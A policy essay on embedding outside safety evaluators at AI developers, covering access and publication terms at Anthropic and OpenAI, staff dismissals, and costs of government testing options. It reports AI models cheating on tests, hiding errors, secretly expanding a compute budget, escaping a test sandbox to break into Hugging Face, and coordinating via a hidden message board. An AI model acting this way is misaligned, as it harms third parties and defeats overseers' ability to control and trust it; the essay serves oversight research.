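Evaluators want a version of the model without safeguards because a refusal is ambiguous. A model that won't design a toxin may be unable to, or it may be able to but refuse until someone finds the right wording. But these versions are dangerous to share. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns of what a malicious insider could do with a capable model that has no guardrails, and an evaluation body that receives one has to guard against the same risk.

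The reasoning text helps evaluators interpret what a model did. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time in its tests, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, according to Mowshowitz's post on thezvi, *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the constraint it was breaking. Actions alone would rarely reveal this, since a model may act the same way whether it misreads a rule or ignores it. The text is imperfect evidence, though, because a model may leave out important parts of its reasoning.

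Access to a model's internals becomes important once the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could look harmless until people start using it. Researchers can look for signs of that recognition in the model's internal activity, although the methods are still at an early stage.

Checkpoints show how a behaviour develops. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo and OpenAI also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as this training went on, models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences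 over users' instructions. An evaluator with only the finished model could find this habit but would struggle to work out which rewards had produced it.

Internal records let evaluators check the company's own claims. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". A reader with only the summary could hardly have found this mistake. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, which makes a single miscounted answer matter more.

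Evaluators can do much of this work remotely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need deeper access than the public interface provides, and discuss how to protect both them and the developer's data when they work from outside. Remote access works well for checkpoints and logs, but less well for getting to know staff, who "help you find your blind spots", as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

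### Does testing the finished model come too late?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

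Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, with their guardrails off. According to Transformer, the models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which was hosting the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The authorities received a report of the break-in before either company understood what was happening.

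Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). This access let them learn things that nobody could have learned by questioning a finished model. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. According to METR's published account of the investigation, there were about 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attackers seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than trying to steal the answers.

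The incident supports Apollo's argument, but less clearly than Apollo suggests. No test of a final version could have prevented the unreleased model from taking part, because it had no final version yet. Outside evaluators had examined the other model, Sol, just before a version of it helped to break into another company. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates Sol's system card to 9 July and lists Apollo's assessment of the model for deception and sabotage. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July.

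OpenAI had probably been warned, too. AISI found similarly high rates of cheating in two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Mowshowitz notes that their most common cheat was to attack a system other than the target, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. If OpenAI had these results before July, as seems likely, it knew about this behavior but ran the test in an environment that could not contain it. The incident is therefore better evidence for Apollo's point about company procedures than for its point about timing. To prevent the attack, an evaluator would have needed to inspect the test environment.

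Late testing is useless against some other harms inside a company. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that another of its unreleased models had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, so no pre-release test would have taken place. A model could also quietly falsify the experiments that researchers use to build its successor. Testing the successor might reveal a problem, but probably not its source.

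Late testing still catches many flaws, especially in the product that customers will use. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The attacker could control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. Testing an early checkpoint of the model would probably have missed this attack, because it depended on the software around the model.

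A few weeks before release can also be enough to catch a model that misbehaves often and doesn't hide it. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and found it cheating in about 1–2% of test cases. In one, o3 rewrote the timing functions to make its slow program appear fast. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest* also describes an Apollo test in which o3 raised part of its 100-unit computing budget to 500 units and concealed the change.

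Early tests can't replace late ones, because the model continues to change. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team concluded that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version, including further training by the evaluators. Final testing matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

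The right time to test depends on the danger. Evaluators should look for covert misbehaviour during training, inspect the company's containment before agents start risky work there, and test for misuse by customers shortly before release. AISI has usefully suggested running the early tests on any model that overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training. If OpenAI had agreed to this, evaluators would probably have tested the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

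Outsiders will always know less about a training run than the people who designed it. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* concedes this but argues that detecting "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, takes a separate skill. One outside group can build that skill and use it at several developers. This is a good reason to have such a group, though the group will still need each developer's engineers to explain what it finds.

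### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and don't need approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review.

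Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

Keeping customer data closed protects people who never agreed to an audit, but it limits what METR can learn about how the models behave when customers use them. The exclusion of architecture is harder to assess. Reuters reported that material a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes. If a new design moved part of a model's reasoning out of readable text, monitors that rely on the text would miss that part. METR could probably observe the effect but might have no right to learn that the design caused it.

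Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has also promised to describe the limits of its scope and access in its report.

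Anthropic had apparently wanted tighter terms. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic says a good outside evaluation needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its lowest tier fails this standard because evaluators can't publish without the company's agreement. Readers of SecureBio's review should know that Anthropic could have blocked its publication.

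### What OpenAI's four assessors may see and publish

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each assessor a particular job. The details come from the company's announcement, as quoted or summarised by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will test its four claims about subversion.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings.
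- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

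Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. METR can sample checkpoints and read monitoring records from its chosen run, and will set its own priorities within that run. Few evaluators have had comparable access before a release. Goodfire's job, by contrast, looks more like contract work for OpenAI, as thezvi remarks.

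Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

A similar rule applies to publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. A reader could still end up with a serious conclusion and little evidence for it, and would then have to rely on Apollo's reputation. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* defends this kind of arrangement because a trusted outsider can confirm a developer's claim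 without exposing its secrets.

The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI provides a "formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the point independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If its agreed scope doesn't include those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

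The rule has a legitimate reason, since engineers can be wrong and published mistakes are hard to correct. But it gives OpenAI control over the information that evaluators can't get from documents. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, though the public would learn far less from "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring" than from the statement itself.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

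Von Arx thinks not. She told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

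OpenAI replied, also in Boise State Public Radio's report, that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to more employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

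The critics are right that the November terms don't provide employee-like access in any ordinary sense, even if they satisfy the vaguer wording of the White House Accord. An employee who assesses risk can normally read what colleagues write to one another, follow a problem into another team and talk to whoever knows about it. OpenAI's assessors can't read those messages, and they need permission to widen their scope or meet someone new.

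OpenAI could still honour the pledge in a later phase, and Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. It would be a good sign if the next agreements adopted Anthropic's approach, which lets employees share anything outside a few closed categories. OpenAI's current approach allows sharing only what the agreement permits.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

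Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

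OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published, including that it continue to work with outside researchers.

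Outsiders can't tell who is right because neither side has published the evidence that would settle it. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, which counts against that fear but doesn't show that the dismissals were fair.

The letter warned that the dismissals had frightened former colleagues, which is easy to believe. Engineers at OpenAI know that the man whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, and that the company has not said publicly what he did wrong. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a cautious engineer would conclude that it is safer to say little to evaluators.

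The list of approved employees may help the few people on it, since they presumably have permission to talk. It doesn't help a junior engineer who notices a problem and isn't on the list. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help more, particularly if the company also wrote down what employees may share, so that nobody has to guess whether a helpful answer would breach policy.

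### Access by agreement and access by law

British and American government evaluators have no stronger right of access than METR or Apollo. OpenAI describes its agreements with both countries' institutes as voluntary. According to NIST, the agreements that CAISI signed with three developers in May 2026 cover testing before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing by both institutes during development. A voluntary agreement can give a government access to models without safeguards and to some unfinished models. But the developer can also end it, as AISI found in September when it stopped receiving new models.

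Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can do so when a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It may appoint independent experts and request access through the model's API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

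This power would have been of limited use against the Hugging Face attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the more capable of the two models was probably one of these. Article 92 also doesn't mention a right to interview staff or to keep evaluators in a company's offices. It is better suited to investigating a model already on the market in depth than to following the next one through training.

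AISI has testers but no right to require access to a model. The AI Office is in nearly the opposite position, because it was short of testing capacity in early 2026.

Courts can also compel disclosure, but usually only after harm has occurred. In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal records that evaluators with voluntary access have no right to see. That process may take years, so it can't replace evaluators who can see the records within a week.

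Where access is voluntary, a larger budget can't buy the right to test on a particular date, see records the company wants to keep closed, or interview employees it hasn't made available. Money does help make the developer more willing to grant access, because it pays for skilled staff whose work is useful to the company. CAISI's team reported two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI to fix, and a company that gets such help has a reason to invite the team back.

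That incentive is strongest for flaws that the developer wants to fix quietly, and much weaker for findings that would delay a profitable launch or show that the company misled the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A publicly funded team inside a developer might also achieve little if the developer could ask it to leave.

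## How does funding an embedded team differ from funding an external consortium?

A government that wants evaluators inside a developer can send its own staff or pay a non-profit to send people. It can also fund a consortium that works from outside. The choice determines who gives the evaluators their instructions, who owns what they write and whose signature gets them access.

### Following the money

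| | Civil servants inside a developer | Non-profit with a public grant | External consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the evaluators | the public institute | the non-profit | each member organisation |
| Who directs them | the institute | the non-profit, within the terms of the grant | the public body if it pays by contract; otherwise mostly the members |
| Who owns the results | the government | usually the non-profit, with a licence for the government | whoever the contract names; without one, usually the member that did the work |
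| Who signs the access agreement | the institute and the developer | the non-profit and the developer | the public body or individual members, if anyone does |

An embedded team is simplest to fund when its members are civil servants. The legislature votes money to a department, the department passes it to its institute, and the institute pays the salaries. The institute then signs an access agreement and sends its staff to the developer. CAISI had part of this arrangement in May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, those agreements also let experts from other parts of government join CAISI's evaluations. A company that accepts visiting officials for a test could also host some of them in its offices, but nothing in the announcement suggests that any of the three has done so.

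A grant adds another organisation and another negotiation. The institute invites proposals, chooses a non-profit and pays it in instalments, and the non-profit hires the evaluators and negotiates with the developer. If the institute awards the grant before access is agreed, the non-profit may be paying evaluators who have nowhere to work. If it requires applicants to have access first, only groups that developers already like can apply. The government could avoid both problems by negotiating access itself and reserving the right to bring in a grantee.

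American law also limits how closely an agency can direct a grantee. A grant supports work the recipient wants to do, while a contract buys a service for the government, so an agency that wants to choose every question should use a contract. But a grant's looser terms have an advantage, because an administration would find it harder to suppress a finding that belongs to a non-profit. CAISI stopped publishing its own assessments in June 2026, as soon as the administration told it to.

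No government has announced that it pays for either kind of embedded team. An unpublished arrangement is possible, especially for classified work, but the known teams at Anthropic use the company's money or their own. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio comes closest to the grant model. It is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, and it has won contracts from CAISI and the European Commission, as SecureBio (2026) announced. But those contracts pay it to develop biological tests, not to work inside a company.

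An external consortium often has no access agreement, so its members depend on the developer's ordinary customer terms, which can forbid testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up's licence that would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies have more protection when they buy AI products, because White House guidance tells them to ensure their contracts don't block their own tests. This doesn't help with a model that a company uses only internally.

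### The NIST consortium

An agency can attract many organisations to a consortium without paying them, as the US government did with its AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST invited organisations to join on 2 November 2023 and received more than 600 letters of interest in 75 days. By 8 February 2024, the consortium had more than 200 members. NIST's (2024) member list includes developers such as Anthropic and Amazon, as well as Apollo Research and Accenture, which both agreed two years later to embed evaluators in developers. Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also joined.

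Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under American law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but can't pay its partners, so members had to fund their own staff. This helps explain why the consortium started quickly, since nobody had to agree on a price or promise a finished product.

The consortium first met in person in December 2024, ten months after its launch, and by then had more than 290 members. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, members presented a template for companies to report voluntarily on how they manage the risks of generative AI. They also discussed how to evaluate chemical and biological misuse, and the difficulty of building safeguards against deliberate misuse. This work is useful groundwork, but it doesn't include a test of any named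 frontier model.

The consortium then said little publicly about its work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* criticized NIST in 2026 for not publicly sharing records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That criticism is slightly unfair because NIST had published an account of the December meeting, but an outsider would still struggle to name anything the consortium did in 2025.

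In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and gave it new aims, including promoting the use of American AI. It planned six task groups, including one to write early drafts of standards for testing AI systems and another to restart the earlier work on chemical and biological security. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said in July that activity should resume "in earnest" in August, twenty months after the first plenary. In that time OpenAI had gone from o1 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

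The new membership agreement also shows that the consortium is not a testing body. It gives members one approved statement about their participation, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium." Members may not make any other public statements about the consortium, and they must send NIST a draft of any opinion article they plan to publish. METR's evaluators can write more freely about Anthropic than members can about the consortium.

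The NIST consortium is still a reasonable place to agree on how to measure things, since developers, banks and unions all have a seat, and it costs the government little. Having developers in the group would be a serious problem only if the group had to judge their models. But a government that wants a particular model tested by a particular date has to pay somebody to test it.

### The European Commission's tender

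In spring 2025, the European Commission's AI Office announced plans to hire outside contractors to help it enforce the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The office divided €9.08 million into six lots that organisations could bid for separately.

| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8m |
| Cyber offence | €2.0m |
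| Loss of control | €1.8m |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2m |
| Software and infrastructure for testing agents | €1.08m |

For each of the five risks, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much risk is too much. They then build tests that are "private to the Commission", according to the European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*. They also fit existing public tests into the same framework, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and brief officials on new models and incidents. The Commission can order more complex work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, as needed.

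Private tests stay out of models' training data, and the Commission can keep using them if it changes contractors. But other evaluation bodies can't check the tests or compare results unless the Commission shares them.

The non-profit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, leading a consortium with SecureBio and the risk-modelling specialist SaferAI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons themselves, and Equistamp for building the tests. The consulting firm Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical lot with four organisations, including the Dutch research institute TNO, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. These consortia bring together more kinds of specialist than a public institute is likely to employ itself, but a developer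 is unlikely to give desks to people from so many organisations.

The Commission took about six months to get from the call for tenders to the first work. Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reported in mid-July 2025 that the call was open, with bids due on 25 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 before bidding closed. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the sociotechnical project began with a meeting in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028. The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to begin seven months after that meeting.

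The contracts are also small for what they cover. They total €9.08 million over three years, or about €3 million a year for six subjects. The lot led by FAR.AI gets about €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. One laboratory trial like the $1.9 million study of novices would use up most of that lot's three-year total, so the Commission can order few uplift studies of that kind.

Charity has covered some of the difference. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI, a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, $500,000 to develop tests for that consortium, which is a large sum relative to the €1.2 million contract. The contract price therefore understates the cost of the work, and a government that copied the tender without charitable funding should expect to pay more or get less.

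### Comparing the costs

A government that embedded six evaluators at each of six developers, the number of companies that signed the White House Accord, would fund 36 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including salary, pension, insurance, equipment and travel, the total would be $14.4 million a year, excluding computing and shared specialists. That is almost one and a half times CAISI's entire appropriation for fiscal 2026, but less than a fifth of what Britain had planned to spend on AISI even before the October Budget. The assumed cost fits a non-profit such as METR better than the US civil service, where salaries stop at about $250,000.

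For a single developer, the embedded team costs a fixed $2.4 million a year. Assume that a consortium costs $0.4 million a year for coordination and $250,000 for each study it carries out. With n studies a year, the two cost the same when

2.4 = 0.4 + 0.25 × n

which gives n = 8. With three studies a year the consortium costs $1.15 million, less than half as much as the team. With twelve it costs $3.4 million.

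The price of a study is the least certain of these numbers, and changing it alone moves the answer a long way.

| Price of one study | Where the price comes from | Studies a year at which the costs meet |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | a charity's grant for a six-month task force | 10 |
| $250,000 | assumed above | 8 |
| $468,000 | a six-month contract for AISI | about 4 |

The cheapest example is the Founders Pledge grant to Apart Research, a non-profit that is testing models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office. The most expensive is a £348,959 contract that Britain awarded to the research organisation RAND Europe, according to Contracts Finder (2026). It required RAND Europe to develop ways to spot risks from AI in critical infrastructure, so the price covers expert work on methods, not model testing. Neither example is close enough to a model evaluation to settle which option is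 cheaper, but if studies cost as much as RAND Europe's, an embedded team becomes cheaper at five studies a year.

The assumed price of $250,000 per study is at least consistent with the report's assumptions about labour. An evaluator who costs $400,000 a year and works 44 weeks costs about $9,100 a week, so $250,000 pays for 27 or 28 evaluator-weeks. METR used about 28 evaluator-weeks to work out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Eight studies at that price take 220 evaluator-weeks, and the $0.4 million for coordination pays for another 44. The total of 264 equals what six residents supply in a year.

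The two arrangements cost the same at eight studies because both pay the same rate for the same amount of work, so the calculation can't show that one is more efficient. It does show that a government pays for the residents whether or not it has enough work for them, but pays for most of the consortium only when it orders work.

### What equal money finds out

Commissioning eight studies means choosing eight questions in advance. In January 2026, an official planning a year of studies on OpenAI might have ordered tests of its models' hacking skills, their help with biological weapons and their tendency to cheat, but almost certainly not a study of whether the company's agents would build a secret message board. The investigators who found the board were working on OpenAI's premises, although they already knew there had been an attack to investigate. An embedded team can change its plans when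 it notices something strange, while a contractor with a fixed price has good reason to finish the agreed study.

Residents also get better at the job. By the tenth month they know which logs are reliable and which engineer understands the monitoring system. An outside contractor has to relearn some of this for every study, and pays for that time out of the $250,000.

But six residents can't be experts in everything. If none of them is a virologist, spending more months embedded won't help them judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. A consortium could give one of its eight studies to virologists and the next to people who have defended a power grid, and the government would pay each group only for the weeks its study takes.

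The consortium is also better at comparing developers. It can run the same test, with the same tools and budget per attempt, on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Six embedded teams would each see different records and follow different leads. If the team at Google reported twice as many incidents as the team at Meta, a minister couldn't tell whether Google was less safe or just kept better records. A common list of questions would help, though time spent on it would leave residents less time to investigate what nobody expected.

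Embedded teams cannot reach some models, so Western governments can test them only from outside. Chinese developers are unlikely to host evaluators working for the American or British government, but anyone can download and test a Chinese model with open weights.

### Starting, keeping secrets and running out of money

Private embedding can begin quickly. Anthropic named Accenture six days after Amodei published his essay, and OpenAI signed its four agreements about nine weeks after Altman's pledge. A public institute that has to recruit new residents could need six months before the first one starts. It could move much faster by sending people it already employs, but it would then do less testing elsewhere.

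Public contracts can be quick too. Bids for the RAND Europe contract closed on 5 December 2025, the British government awarded it two weeks later, and work began on 5 January. The European tender took more than four months to get from the bid deadline to the start of work. The British government bought the study through a list of pre-approved suppliers. An evaluation body could keep a similar list of biologists, chemists and security firms, so that it only has to negotiate the task and the price when a worrying model arrives.

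A small embedded team can protect secrets more easily than a consortium can. Six residents can read sensitive records on the developer's hardware without taking copies home. A consortium like FAR.AI's would have to protect the same records on the computers of six organisations. NIST requires consortium members to name every individual who takes part, even informally, which helps it know who is involved but doesn't secure their computers.

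American civil servants can also go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets, under a law specific to government officials and employees. Stealing trade secrets is a crime for anyone, but a non-profit employee who disclosed them carelessly would more often be fired or sued. The best reason to use civil servants as residents is that they can hold clearances and compare what they see inside a company with secret intelligence. If Chinese hackers had targeted a developer's training systems, the government might be able to tell its own staff, but not METR, what to look for.

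Yet a developer may be more willing to tell a non-profit about its problems than to tell the state. In 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. After that, an engineer might hesitate to tell a Commerce Department official about a failed safeguard. A non-profit can't block models, can pay more than the civil service, and may already have experienced evaluators, so it is probably the better choice for a first publicly funded pilot. A government with a larger programme would have more reason to insist on its own staff, because it would need people who can use intelligence and answer to ministers.

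The two arrangements are vulnerable to different kinds of funding loss. If Congress doesn't pass a budget in time, most federal employees without separate funding have to stop work. NIST stopped updating most of its website during one such lapse. Federal residents would probably have to leave their desks until the lapse ended, perhaps in the middle of a training run they were following. A non-profit that had already received its grant could carry on. A permanent cut is harder on the non-profit, because the institute could bring its residents back to test models from outside, while the non-profit might have to dismiss its own.

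When a paid consortium's contract ends, it loses its specialists, but the government can keep the tests, as the Commission intends to. An unpaid consortium has little to lose, and NIST could revive its own after a long silence partly because it had never paid the members' salaries.

### Scale AI's proposal

Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that government decide what it wants to know and let companies do the testing. Officials would choose which risks to test for, such as attacks on a power grid. Outside evaluators would build and run the tests, and developers would provide early access. Officials would then interpret the results and warn whoever needed to prepare. Scale AI says government could begin at once, without a new law or agency.

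Scale AI has an obvious commercial interest, because it sells services to AI developers, builds evaluations for governments and would expect to win some of the contracts. The outside evaluators it calls "the backbone" of the system include Scale AI itself. But it also has experience with the arrangement. In February 2025 it began developing tests with the American institute that became CAISI, and it has done similar work with Britain and South Korea.

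The idea has merit because an official who has spent years planning cyber operations knows which attacks would matter most, and a testing company knows how to turn them into tests. The proposal would also let the government prepare tests before it needed them and use them on foreign models. Scale AI wants the United States to be able to assess a new Chinese model within days of its release, and an embedded team at an American company would not help with that.

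The proposal is weaker on access. Scale AI complains that developers control what outsiders can test and how, but its proposal relies on agreements that developers would sign voluntarily. Although it says these should become more formal and systematic, a developer could still refuse to renew one. The proposal also concentrates on what a model can do. Even a well-made test of hacking skill would not have revealed that OpenAI was running its agents in an environment that couldn't contain them.

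The government also needs its own technical staff to judge the work it buys. Suppose a contractor reports that a model can't help with a pathogen. Officials have to know whether the contractor tried hard enough, since poor elicitation produces the same result as a safe model. If nobody in government can rerun the test, officials have to take the contractor's word. They should be particularly reluctant to do so when the contractor also sells services to the developer.

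### A public core with outside specialists

A government could instead employ a core team that holds the access agreements, does most of the routine testing and hires outside specialists for the rest. The EU AI Office already works roughly like this. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Forty people should be enough to supervise six sets of contractors, though they also have to enforce the AI Act. The unit more obviously needs outside biologists than outside hackers, so it is slightly odd that cyber offence was the largest lot.

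Britain buys outside help too. AISI had over 100 technical staff in 2026 and still needed RAND Europe's work on infrastructure. The United States draws many of its specialists from other parts of government through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). By May 2026 it included people from more than ten agencies, including the departments of Defense and Energy, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Borrowed officials are cheap, and many presumably have security clearances already, but they have other jobs and their own agencies can call them back.

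The same specialists can serve several governments. SecureBio's contracts with CAISI and the Commission could save both some work and make their biological tests easier to compare, but a mistake in SecureBio's methods could mislead both. Because SecureBio is also reviewing Anthropic's risk report, its government customers need clear rules about which employees may see what information. An evaluator who knows the Commission's private tests shouldn't discuss them with Anthropic, whose models will have to take them.

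A mixed programme need not cost more than 36 residents. With the same assumed prices, it might look like this:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| two residents at each of six developers (12 people) | $4.8m |
| core team of ten at the institute | $4.0m |
| coordination of outside specialists | $0.4m |
| 20 outside studies | $5.0m |
| Total | $14.2m |

This is $200,000 less than the 36 residents would cost. Two people can't examine a frontier developer thoroughly, but they can notice a problem and describe it well enough for someone else to investigate. If the residents at OpenAI saw agents attacking systems outside their task, the core team could send three more people for a month and hire a security firm to examine the test environment. The team could then run the same check at the other five developers.

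For this to work, the institute should sign one access agreement with each developer, including the right to bring in approved contractors. Otherwise every specialist has to negotiate separately, and the residents may wait months for help with a problem they have already found. The AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint independent experts when it evaluates a model.

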